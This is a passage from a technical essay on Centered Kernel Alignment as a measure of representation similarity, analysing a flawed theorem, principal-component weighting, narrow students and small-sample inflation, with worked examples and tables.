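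We can work out exactly when the bound holds for the uncentred score. Setting $1-A\le\varepsilon$ and simplifying gives

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{n^2}{\|K\|^2}$$

$r$ is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the cloud effectively occupies. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 100 for the 200 vectors above, whose variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. The bound fails for those vectors when ε exceeds 0.0198, and for a student with its variance spread evenly over 500 dimensions when ε exceeds 0.004. The bound holds for every ε only when $r$ is 1, meaning the features sit at two opposite points.

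Cortes and colleagues' example of two opposite groups of points is this special case. When the groups are equally large, the example's modified Gram matrix is twice the theorem's $\tilde K$ at ε = ½. Cortes and colleagues had therefore used the same construction to argue for adding the centring step 13 years before Bhattarai and colleagues used it against CKA.

Cortes and colleagues' experiments suggest that centring often matters little in practice but can matter a great deal. On the Splice dataset, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was negative without centring. On the other four datasets they tested, the correlation was high with or without centring, and the largest gap was between 0.86 without it and 0.96 with it.

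### Two errors in the proof

The bound fails because of a step that uses an inequality in the wrong direction. To prove that the CKA distance is at most ε, Bhattarai and colleagues have to show that

$$\langle K,\tilde K\rangle\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\|K\|\,\|\tilde K\|$$

The unknown norm $\|\tilde K\|$ is on the smaller side. We may replace it with something larger, since a left side that exceeds the larger quantity must also exceed the original one. Bhattarai and colleagues replace it with something smaller, the lower bound

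$$\|\tilde K\|\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\|K\|-\varepsilon n$$

For the 200 vectors at ε = 0.1, this gives only a lower bound of 18 − 20 = −2 on the norm, which is actually 26.9. The required inequality is false because its left side is 360 and its right side is 484. Replacing the norm with the lower bound changes the right side to −36, which makes the inequality appear true.

Using an upper bound wouldn't fix the proof. The triangle inequality gives $\|\tilde K\|\le(1-\varepsilon)\|K\|+\varepsilon n$, so the proof would require $\|K\|\ge n$. A matrix of $n^2$ inner products between unit vectors has norm $n$ only if every entry is 1 or −1, which again leaves only the case of two opposite points.

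The other error concerns the size of the gap. The difference between the two Gram matrices is $\varepsilon(J-K)$, and multiplying a matrix by ε multiplies its norm by ε. The gap is therefore

$$\|\tilde K-K\|=\varepsilon\,\|K-J\|$$

The published version has √ε instead of ε. For the 200 vectors at ε = 0.1, the true gap is 20.1, but the published formula gives 63.6.

These errors are easy to repair if we restore the centring step. The CKA distance is then 0 for every ε below 1, so the first claim holds without the faulty inequality, and the second needs only the corrected factor. The corrected result is that two representations can have a CKA of 1 and different uncentred Gram matrices, which already follows from the fact that CKA ignores offset and scale.

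### How large the gap is

Bhattarai and colleagues remark that the gap grows with the number of feature vectors, $n$. It does, because $\|K-J\|$ is always at least $n$. But the norm of $K$ grows as well. If we include each of the 200 vectors ten times, both the gap and the norm of $K$ become ten times as large. Relative to $K$, the gap is

$$\frac{\|\tilde K-K\|}{\|K\|}=\varepsilon\sqrt{1+r}$$

The participation ratio $r$ can't exceed the student's width, so adding features to a student of fixed width doesn't make the relative gap grow without limit.

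The relative gap can still be large. For the 200 vectors at ε = 0.1, it is 1.005, so the Gram matrix has changed by slightly more than its own norm. The shift adds 0.1 to every entry of the matrix and accounts for 400 of the squared absolute gap of 404. Shrinking the cloud accounts for the other 4. Centring reduces the absolute gap from 20.1 to 2, and rescaling removes the rest.

The CKA distance is also smaller than the Gram matrix distance partly because it is a squared quantity. For small changes, 1 − CKA is roughly half the square of the relative Gram matrix distance. A relative distance of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a CKA distance of only about 0.005, even when both measures respond to the same change. The first row of the table is an example.

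### When offset and scale matter

There is a case for the authors' stricter standard, because the construction changes the angles between features. All rows have length 1, so the entries of the Gram matrix are cosines. At ε = 0.5, opposite features become perpendicular, and perpendicular features end up 60 degrees apart. A program that treats two items as related when their cosine is at least 0.5 would accept pairs that it rejected before.

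The change could also matter for superposition, which motivates much of Bhattarai and colleagues' paper. Suppose a model represents an input as the sum of its active feature vectors and detects a feature by taking the inner product of that sum with the feature's own vector. If ten perpendicular features are active and an eleventh is not, the reading for the eleventh is 0. After the construction with ε = 0.1, each active feature adds 0.1 to that reading, so it becomes 1, the same as if the eleventh feature were the only one active. At ε = 0.3, every pair in the 200-vector example would exceed the limit of 0.2 that Bhattarai and colleagues used to define near-orthogonality for their synthetic vectors.

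But later layers can easily avoid this interference if they can adapt. A detector that ignores the shared coordinate reads 0.9 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. A whole layer can also compensate, as it could for the stretched student. Dividing its weights by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ and giving the extra coordinate a weight of zero leaves its output exactly the same.

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, builds a theory of distillation on this kind of compensation. Han argues that a student should learn the teacher's representation only up to rotation and uniform rescaling, because the next layer can undo any such change. When Han gradually rotated the activations of a layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a loss that compares coordinates directly rose to about 700,000, while 1 − CKA and a loss based on normalised Gram matrices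 stayed at 0. The unnormalised Gram matrix distance would also stay at 0 under rotation, but it would rise under a change of scale, even though the next layer can undo that change.

Han's set of allowed changes doesn't include shifts, so under that theory the new teacher isn't equivalent to the old one. But a linear layer can absorb a shift by changing its bias, the constant it adds to each output, and in this construction it doesn't need a bias to do so. The argument is less exact for Transformers. Han notes that they normalise activations between layers, often with a separate learned scale for each neuron, and that this can prevent the next layer from fully undoing a rotation. A shared offset can also cause problems there, because it contributes to the length by which the normalisation divides.

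Whether the stricter standard is useful therefore depends on which component takes the student's representation as input. Offset and scale matter if that component is fixed, such as the teacher's own next layer or a search system with a fixed cosine threshold. They matter less for a search system that only ranks items by cosine, because the construction applies the same order-preserving formula to every cosine. If the student's later layers train with the representation, as they usually do in distillation, those layers can learn to compensate for the offset and scale.

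### What a counterexample needs

If we subtract the new teacher's mean row and scale every row back to length 1, as the theorem's premises require, we recover the old teacher exactly. In a convincing counterexample, the change in geometry has to remain after these steps while CKA stays close to 1. Bhattarai and colleagues' illustration, in which only some vectors move along new perpendicular directions, meets this requirement. That illustration, their synthetic experiment and their results with language models don't depend on Theorem 1.

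## Moving points along new perpendicular directions

Bhattarai and colleagues illustrate perpendicular displacement with a teacher whose vectors all start at two opposite points, or poles. They move some of the vectors perpendicular to the line between the poles, then compare the teacher before and after the move with a student that has fewer dimensions and copies the two poles exactly. According to the caption, CKA with the student "fails to differentiate" the two versions of the teacher.

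A perfect score can't be literally right, because it requires the same geometry up to shift and uniform scale. The displaced version must score below 1, and how far below depends on whether the displaced vectors share one new axis or each have their own, which the caption leaves unclear. Suppose 500 vectors sit at +1 and 500 at −1, and we move half of the vectors at each point by 2 in a new perpendicular direction. CKA with the student is 0.996 if each displaced vector has its own axis and 0.71 if they all share one.

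### CKA in terms of principal components

We can explain the difference by writing both Gram matrices in terms of principal components. Each component gives every input a score, which is the input's coordinate along that direction. Let $u_i$ be the list of scores on the teacher's component $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along that component. For the student, we write $w_j$ and $\mu_j$. Apart from a constant factor that cancels later,

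$$K=\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad L=\sum_j\mu_j\,w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}$$

The inner product of the tables $uu^{\mathsf T}$ and $ww^{\mathsf T}$ is $(u\cdot w)^2$. Lists of scores on different components of the same model are perpendicular, so the norm of $K$ is just the square root of the sum of the $\lambda_i^2$. Putting these together gives a formula from Kornblith and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

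Since both clouds are centred, $u_i\cdot w_j$ is the correlation between the inputs' scores on a teacher component and on a student component. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, weighting each by the product of the two components' variances. The unweighted sum, divided by the width of the narrower network, is a CCA score. Kornblith and colleagues note that other weightings are possible and describe a family of measures that runs from CCA through linear regression to CKA.

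If the student copies a teacher component exactly, that component contributes $\lambda_i^2$ to the numerator. A component with a tenth of the variance of another therefore contributes a hundredth as much. Variance scales with the square of a coordinate's size, so shrinking a coordinate to a tenth of its size reduces its weight by a factor of 10,000.

### Losing one component

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, isolated the effect of a single principal component in recordings of brain activity from five experiments on nonhuman primates. In each dataset, they replaced the scores on that component with random noise of the same variance, then compared the altered data with the original.

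With many samples, the noise is almost uncorrelated with every component of the original. The scrambled component $k$ therefore disappears from the numerator of CKA but still counts in both norms:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

So the drop in CKA is proportional to the square of the component's variance, while the drop in NBS is proportional to the variance. The measured scores closely followed these formulas on all five datasets. In a separate experiment, Cloos and colleagues found that artificial data optimised for CKA can reach a high score before it reproduces the smaller components.

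The table below applies the formulas to a representation whose three components have variances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It also shows what happens if the student leaves a component out instead of filling it with noise.

| Component lost | CKA, noise instead | NBS, noise instead | CKA, left out | NBS, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Second (0.2) | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
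| Third (0.1) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A student that leaves a component out gets a higher CKA score than one that puts something else in its place, even though neither retains any of the lost component. Leaving the component out also shrinks the student's own norm, so each score becomes the square root of the score with a replacement.

Cloos and colleagues also convert both scores to angles and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an NBS of 0.90 becomes 0.71 and a CKA of 0.98 becomes 0.88. The conversion makes differences near the top of the range easier to see, but it can't change which of two students has the higher CKA.

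### A hundred groups that barely affect the score

A student can also lose many small components at once. Suppose a teacher represents 1,000 items in 100 groups of ten, with five items from each group at each pole. The teacher's first coordinate is +1 or −1, depending on the item's pole. Its other 100 coordinates, one per group, are 1 for the item's own group and 0 for the rest. The student keeps only the first coordinate.

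The pole has a variance of 1. After centring, the group coordinates have a total variance of 0.99, spread evenly over 99 perpendicular directions. (There is one direction fewer than there are groups because each item's group coordinates always add up to 1.) Almost exactly half of the teacher's variance therefore encodes the groups, and the student has lost all of it. The scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+99\times0.01^2}}=0.995,\qquad \mathrm{NBS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{1.99}}=0.71$$

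A linear probe on the teacher can identify every item's group. No classifier on the student can do better than a random guess among the 100 groups, because an item's pole gives no information about its group.

The Gram matrix shows why CKA hardly changes. Before centring, the teacher's inner product for two items equals the student's, plus 1 if the items are in the same group. Only ten of the 1,000 cells in each row of the matrix belong to the item's own group, so the teacher and student agree on 99% of the cells. The remaining 1% greatly affects searches for similar items. In the teacher, the four other items with the same group and pole are at distance 0 from any given item, and everything else is at least 1.41 away. The student puts all 500 items of a pole at the same point.

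A second student keeps the 100 group coordinates and drops the pole. It distinguishes all the groups and loses only one binary property, but its CKA with the teacher is 0.10. Its NBS is 0.71, about the same as the first student's.

More generally, suppose the teacher has one large component, which the student keeps, and the student loses a share $v$ of the teacher's variance that was spread evenly over $m$ other directions. Then

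$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1-v}{\sqrt{(1-v)^2+v^2/m}},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}=\sqrt{1-v}$$

| Share of variance lost | CKA, 1 direction | CKA, 10 directions | CKA, 100 directions | CKA, 1,000 directions | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

In this formula, a total variance $V$ spread evenly over $m$ directions adds $V^2/m$ to the sum of squares, so it contributes as much to the norm of the Gram matrix as a single direction with variance $V/\sqrt m$. Spreading variance over 100 directions cuts its contribution to a tenth, and spreading it over 1,000 directions cuts it to about a thirtieth, whereas NBS counts variance in full however many directions it is spread over.

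The effect also requires an uneven spectrum. CKA is misleadingly high only when the student keeps a few large components and loses many small ones. If the teacher has 100 components of equal variance and the student keeps 50 of them, CKA and NBS are both 0.71. A student with few dimensions may be unable to keep all the small components.

### Why small movements hardly count

Two papers from 2026 put limits on how much CKA can fall after a small change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, use CKA to test whether one language model derives from another. Each row of their matrices describes how a model's attention (the weights that determine which earlier words it draws on) changes when one word of a prompt changes. They prove that if the centred Gram matrix changes by a fraction ε of its own norm, with ε below 1, then

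$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\le2\varepsilon^2$$

For small changes, the true limit is about a quarter of that. If we treat the two matrices as vectors, the sine of the angle between them can't exceed ε, so CKA is at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$.

Zhang and colleagues also report measured values of ε and CKA for 16 pairs of models. For Llama-2-7B and a model distilled from it, the Gram matrix changed by 4% and CKA was 0.9998. But six of the 16 pairs violate the sharper limit. For Qwen2.5-7B and a distilled version, for example, the reported ε of 0.114 implies a CKA of at least 0.993, but the reported CKA is 0.987, so the two values can't both describe the same pair of matrices. The reported values for all 16 pairs satisfy the paper's looser bound, so that bound doesn't reveal the problem. The proof doesn't depend on these measurements.

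Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, start from the points instead of the Gram matrix. If $X$ is centred and every point moves by the corresponding row of $E$, which is also centred, then up to terms of higher order

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\le\frac{2\,\|E\|^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|}$$

The terms linear in $E$ cancel between the numerator and denominator of CKA because CKA is at its maximum when nothing has moved, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum. Halving a small movement therefore cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter.

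Moving points along new perpendicular directions has even less effect. The second-order terms depend on how much variance $X$ already has in the directions of movement. It has none along new directions, so these terms vanish, and for small movements the loss in CKA is proportional to the fourth power of the distance. For example, the shrunken formality coordinate, with a size of ±s, gave a CKA of $1/\sqrt{1+s^4}$, so halving a small s reduces the loss sixteenfold. The NBS for the same change is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, so halving s reduces its loss only fourfold.

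An experiment by Usama and Chang shows why this matters for interpreting high CKA scores. They compared the activations of language models with and without a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's text. At every layer of 14 models, a linear probe could identify which of five categories the prompt belonged to, with a mean accuracy of 97.8%. Yet CKA between activations with and without the prompt ranged from 0.88 to 1. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode the prompt at every layer but restructure their computation only in some.

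CKA does seem to track something functional here, since in 16 of 17 models, replacing activations in the layers with the lowest CKA changed the output more than replacing them in the layers with the highest. But a CKA near 1 is weak evidence that a prompt left a layer's representation mostly unchanged. The change may carry information even if it is small compared with the representation's largest components. It may also be a shift shared by all tokens (the units of text the model processes). CKA removes such a shift by centring, but the probe can use it because it receives the difference between the activations with and without the prompt.

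### When one new direction dominates

Squaring the variances can also make CKA far too low. We return to the two poles and move half of the points at each pole by a distance $c$ along one shared axis. The new coordinate is $c$ for half of the points and 0 for the rest, which gives it a variance of $c^2/4$. It is uncorrelated with the pole, so the CKA between the old and new clouds is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^4/16}}$$

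The table compares this with giving each displaced point its own axis, for 1,000 points.

| Distance moved | CKA, own axes | CKA, shared axis | NBS, own axes | NBS, shared axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

In every row, a readout that ignores the new axes still returns exactly +1 or −1 for the pole. Giving each displaced point its own axis lets the teacher tell 500 items apart individually, while a shared axis adds only a single binary property. Separate axes also add about twice as much variance, because centring removes part of a shared movement. Yet CKA changes much more when the points share an axis, whereas NBS changes more when the axes are separate.

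Both errors occur because CKA gives little weight to variance spread over many directions and is dominated by variance concentrated in one direction. Whether the score is too high or too low depends on where the information we care about is.

Bhattarai and colleagues' theory requires every vector to have length 1, so a vector that moves sideways must also move closer to the centre along the pole. If half of the vectors at each pole turn by 45 degrees, CKA is 0.97 with separate axes and 0.96 with a shared one. If they turn by 90 degrees, CKA is 0.50 with separate axes and 0.45 with a shared one. With vectors of length 1, CKA therefore drops little for moderate turns and clearly for large ones, on either reading of the figure.

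### The subset-translation theorem

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general result about moving part of a cloud. Take a centred representation $X$, leave a fraction ρ of its points where they are, and move all the others by a distance $c$ in the same direction. The direction can be new or one that $X$ already uses. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the old and the new cloud approaches

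$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\|m\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{r}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the points that stayed in place, the denominator is the average squared length over all points, and $r$ is the participation ratio of $X$, its effective number of dimensions.

The proof uses a movement so large that everything else in the new cloud becomes negligible, so the new cloud's Gram matrix depends only on which points moved. CKA therefore compares the original representation with a single yes-or-no property, whether each point moved, and the formula measures how much of the original structure that property accounts for.

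In the two-pole example, the points that stay are balanced between the poles, so $m$ is zero and CKA approaches 0. If we instead move one entire pole away, ρ is ½, the other factors are 1 and the limit is 1, because two clusters of identical points remain two clusters however far apart they are. The theorem therefore implies that CKA collapses when the split between moved and unmoved points is only weakly related to the largest components of the original representation, not that it always collapses. Davari and colleagues expect the limit to be small in practice.

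As a corollary, a single outlier can greatly reduce CKA. Moving one point is equivalent, after centring, to moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ/(1−ρ) becomes 1/(n−1) for $n$ points. With 10,000 inputs, the limit is usually close to zero even though 9,999 of them have kept their positions relative to one another. But the outlier has to move a long way. If the 10,000 points start at the two poles, at a distance of 1 from the centre, one point has to move sideways by 100 to reduce CKA to 0.71, and by 1,000 to reduce it to 0.01.

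Another corollary is that if a flat boundary separates the moved points from the others, we can choose the direction of movement so that the same boundary still separates them with the same margin. CKA can then fall sharply while a classifier that uses this boundary makes exactly the same decisions.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data first. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube next to it. Then they moved the second cube in a random direction. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2.

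CKA fell so quickly because it discounts variance that is spread over many directions. Each cube has almost the same variance in all 1,000 directions, so its total variance counts only about a thirtieth as much as it would if it were all in one direction. Moving the second cube adds variance in only one direction, so that variance counts in full. We calculate that moving it by 10 reduces CKA to about 0.22, although two random points in the same cube are typically 13 apart. The theorem gives a limit of 0.11 for larger movements.

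Replacing the inner product with a kernel that decreases with distance produced a similar drop in CKA, unless the kernel was very narrow. With a kernel width of 0.2 times the median distance, CKA didn't change at all when the points moved. That kernel also did worse on the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, finding the right layer 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a kernel four times as wide.

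The second test used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Davari and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the last layer before the output, and its flat boundaries separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and modified representations fell to about 0, while the linear classifier's accuracy stayed above 90% on both. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but only when it moved relatively far.

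Multiplying artificial data by random invertible matrices also brought CKA close to 0, even when the mean and spread of the matrix entries were small. A single dominant direction probably explains much of this too, because a large matrix whose entries have a nonzero mean stretches one direction far more than the others. Kornblith and colleagues would not want a measure to ignore such a stretch. Davari and colleagues reply that ignoring it may be reasonable when there are more inputs than neurons.

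In these tests the researchers moved the points deliberately, so the results show how CKA responds to such movements but not how often training produces them. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may not occur in many applications, and say they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA as a whole. They recommend using it alongside other measures, such as the Procrustes distance.

They also found high CKA scores between the early layers of three very different networks: one that had learned CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, one that had memorised random labels, and one that was untrained. Yet the filters in these layers looked very different, and their features were not equally useful to linear probes.

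Davari and colleagues trained networks to change their CKA scores. They started with a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and computed CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to match a chosen pattern of CKA scores while keeping its original outputs. The first and last layers originally had a low CKA, and further training made it high with only a slight loss of accuracy. Training could also raise the scores between all the layers at once. The researchers also trained wide networks to match the CKA pattern of a narrow one without substantially changing their performance. The new pattern largely persisted when they fed the networks microscope images of lymph nodes instead of photographs.

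When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a network whose CKA scores had been raised, they saw that a set of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. The training objective did not specify this shift, but it is an effective way to raise CKA. If the same inputs are far from the rest in two layers, the split between those inputs and the others dominates both Gram matrices.

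Two unrelated representations of 10,000 inputs, each with its variance spread evenly over 100 directions, have a CKA of about 0.01. Moving the same 100 inputs in both representations along a new perpendicular axis, by ten times the typical distance from the centre, raises CKA to 0.99. The positions of the inputs along the original 100 directions are still unrelated.

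## When the student has fewer dimensions than the teacher

A student with fewer dimensions than its teacher may be unable to keep all of the teacher's components, however well it trains. How much this lowers CKA depends on how variance is distributed across the teacher's dimensions.

### Why an exact match can be impossible

CKA can equal 1 only if the teacher's and student's centred rows span the same number of dimensions, and the same condition is necessary for their Gram matrices to be equal. If the teacher's centred rows span 800 dimensions and the student has only 500, no training method can bring CKA to exactly 1 or the Procrustes distance to 0.

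Bhattarai and colleagues assume in their theory that the student has enough dimensions to match the teacher, but in their synthetic experiment it doesn't. The 22,026 random vectors span all 1,000 of the teacher's dimensions, and the student has only 500. Training in small batches hides this shortage because a batch of 256 vectors spans at most 256 dimensions, so the student could match any single batch perfectly even though it can't match the whole set.

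### The CKA ceiling

How close to 1 can a student with $k$ dimensions come? Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the teacher's spectrum and $\mu_1\ge\dots\ge\mu_k$ the student's. Von Neumann's trace inequality states that the inner product of two Gram matrices is largest when their principal components line up in order of size:

$$\langle K,L\rangle\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mu_i$$

The sum stops at $k$ because the student has no further components. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is the rule that a cosine can't exceed 1, the right-hand side is at most

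$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}\mu_i^2}$$

The second factor is the norm of $L$. Dividing by the norms of $K$ and $L$ therefore removes the student's variances altogether and leaves the CKA ceiling:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\le\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

A student reaches the ceiling by keeping the teacher's first $k$ principal components at their original variances and dropping the rest.

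The same two inequalities work for NBS if we apply them to the singular values of $X$ and $Y$, which are the square roots of the variances. The result is the same formula without the squares:

$$\mathrm{NBS}\le\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}$$

The square of the NBS ceiling is just the share of the teacher's variance in its $k$ largest components.

The student that reaches the CKA ceiling also reaches the NBS ceiling, and no other centred student with $k$ dimensions has a smaller Gram matrix distance or Procrustes distance. The same narrow student is therefore best under all four measures, but how good it looks depends on the measure.

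### Why the spectrum matters more than the width

Suppose the teacher has 1,000 dimensions and its $i$-th component has variance $1/i$. The table below gives the ceilings for students of different widths $k$. The last column is for a teacher whose 1,000 variances are all equal, where both ceilings are $\sqrt{k/1000}$.

| Student's dimensions | Share of variance kept | CKA ceiling | NBS ceiling | Both ceilings, equal variances |
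|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 53% | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 69% | 0.997 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 91% | 0.9997 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

A student with ten dimensions can score a CKA of 0.97 even though it drops 990 of the teacher's 1,000 components, which hold 61% of the teacher's variance. If all the teacher's components had equal variance, the same student couldn't score above 0.10, so having fewer dimensions isn't enough on its own to make CKA misleading.

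We can also use the table to infer the minimum number of dimensions a student uses from its CKA. For the $1/i$ teacher, a CKA of 0.97 shows only that the student uses at least ten dimensions, and a CKA of 0.99 shows that it uses at least 30.

The gap between the two ceilings is widest for moderately uneven spectra. If the variances fall more slowly, as $1/\sqrt i$, their squares fall as $1/i$, so the CKA ceilings drop to the values in the NBS column. If the variances fall faster, as $1/i^2$, ten dimensions hold 94% of the variance and the ceilings are 0.9999 for CKA and 0.97 for NBS, so a student could lose 990 components and still score high on both measures.

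Real spectra can drop abruptly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* plots the spectra of a teacher and a distilled student trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Both spectra drop after about 100 dimensions, although the layer has 512. As a rough model, if the first 100 components share 90% of the variance equally and the other 412 share the rest, a student with 50 dimensions has a CKA ceiling of 0.71, low enough to show clearly that something is missing. A student with 100 dimensions has a ceiling of 0.9985, even if the 412 components it lacks are important. Those small components probably include most of what distinguishes two photographs of the same class.

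Dropping evenly spread variance can also lower the score when that variance is only noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a representation of rank $k$ with one that contains strong noise in all directions. For $P$ inputs, their CKA is at most of the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is the equal-variance ceiling with $P$ in place of 1,000. If a teacher had ten useful directions plus such noise, a student that kept only those ten would score about 0.1 on 1,000 inputs.

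A CKA close enough to 1 does rule out a large loss of variance. Yamins and Nayebi show that high linear CKA implies high similarity on a rescaled Procrustes measure. How high CKA has to be depends on the number of dimensions. From a standard inequality for the square roots of matrices, we get

$$\mathrm{NBS}\ge1-\sqrt{\frac{(r_X+r_Y)\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{2}}$$

where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the ranks of the two representations. With ranks of 1,000 and 500, a CKA of 0.99999 guarantees an NBS of at least 0.91. A CKA of 0.997 guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is negative.

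### Why unrelated representations look alike in small samples

CKA can also be high because there are too few inputs for the number of dimensions, even if the student has learned nothing from the teacher.

For example, suppose the teacher's representations are 256 random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the student's are 256 unrelated ones in 500 dimensions. Each Gram matrix has 256 ones on its diagonal, because every vector has an inner product of 1 with itself. The other 65,280 entries are close to zero, since random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The squares of these entries average 1/1000 in the teacher's matrix and 1/500 in the student's, so their sums are about 65 and 131. The squared norms of the two matrices are therefore about 256 + 65 = 321 and 256 + 131 = 387.

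In the numerator of CKA, the matching diagonals contribute 256. The products of the other cells are as often negative as positive and roughly cancel. The score is 256 / √(321 × 387), or about 0.73, and centring barely changes it. If the student's vectors were copies of the teacher's, the score would be 1, so a student that hasn't learned anything already gets most of the maximum score.

The general formula for unrelated random vectors, with $n$ inputs and widths $d_X$ and $d_Y$, is approximately

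$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_X)(1+n/d_Y)}}$$

| Number of inputs | CKA of unrelated vectors in 1,000 and 500 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 0.73 |
| 1,024 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 |
| 22,026 | 0.03 |

The high scores describe the samples correctly. When there are few vectors and many dimensions, all the vectors are almost equally far apart, so the two models' sets of vectors have nearly the same shape. That shape looks the same however we match inputs to points, so we can't tell from the score whether the models treat the same inputs alike.

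Switching to NBS makes this problem worse. For the two sets of 256 vectors, we estimate an NBS of about 0.9. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also found that Procrustes scores rise with the ratio of dimensions to inputs when the data are unrelated.

They attribute the effect to chance covariances between neurons. The numerator of CKA is a sum of squared covariances, one for each pair of a teacher neuron and a student neuron. In a small sample, even unrelated neurons have small covariances by chance, and because these are squared, positive and negative ones don't cancel. With 1,000 teacher neurons and 500 student neurons, the sum can include half a million of these chance contributions.

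An uneven spectrum makes the effect smaller. If we shuffle the student's rows so that they no longer correspond to the teacher's, CKA averages

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ now stand for the participation ratios, the effective numbers of dimensions in the sample. For the $1/i$ teacher, the participation ratio is only about 30 in a sample of 256 inputs, despite its 1,000 dimensions. A shuffled student with a similar spectrum would score about 0.12. So small samples inflate CKA most when the variance is evenly spread, while lost components escape notice when it is uneven.

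### What the inflation does to comparisons

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. The formula above implies a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 here, and CKA would approach 1 only if both matrices became wider.

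They then compared two image networks with recordings of human brain activity. For functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), they gave the networks one image from each of the 720 classes that the participants had seen. Plain CKA was only slightly higher when they matched the recordings to the right images than when they shuffled the recordings. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head, shuffling made no difference. Without the shuffled comparison, one could easily have mistaken the scores for evidence that the networks process images as the brain does.

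The inflation is a particular problem when comparing students of different widths. Against a 1,000-dimensional teacher on 256 inputs, an unrelated random student scores about 0.52 with 128 dimensions, 0.73 with 500 and 0.80 with 1,000. A researcher unaware of this could conclude that wider students inherit more of the teacher's geometry. Comparing students of the same width on the same inputs is safer, because chance affects their scores by similar amounts if their spectra are similar. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* uses plain CKA, but its main comparison is between distilled and label-trained students with identical architectures.

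Gröger and colleagues found that such an artefact had affected Huh and colleagues' well-known 2024 claim that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve. Gröger's team repeated the test on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 image–text pairs, and some models had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that only checks whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours.

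Part of the inflation came from reporting only the highest-scoring pair of layers. Researchers often compute CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of another, then report the maximum. More layers give more chances of a high score, so deeper models look more similar even when their representations are random. The same applies if someone reports only the score for the teacher layer that best matches a student layer.

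### Debiased CKA

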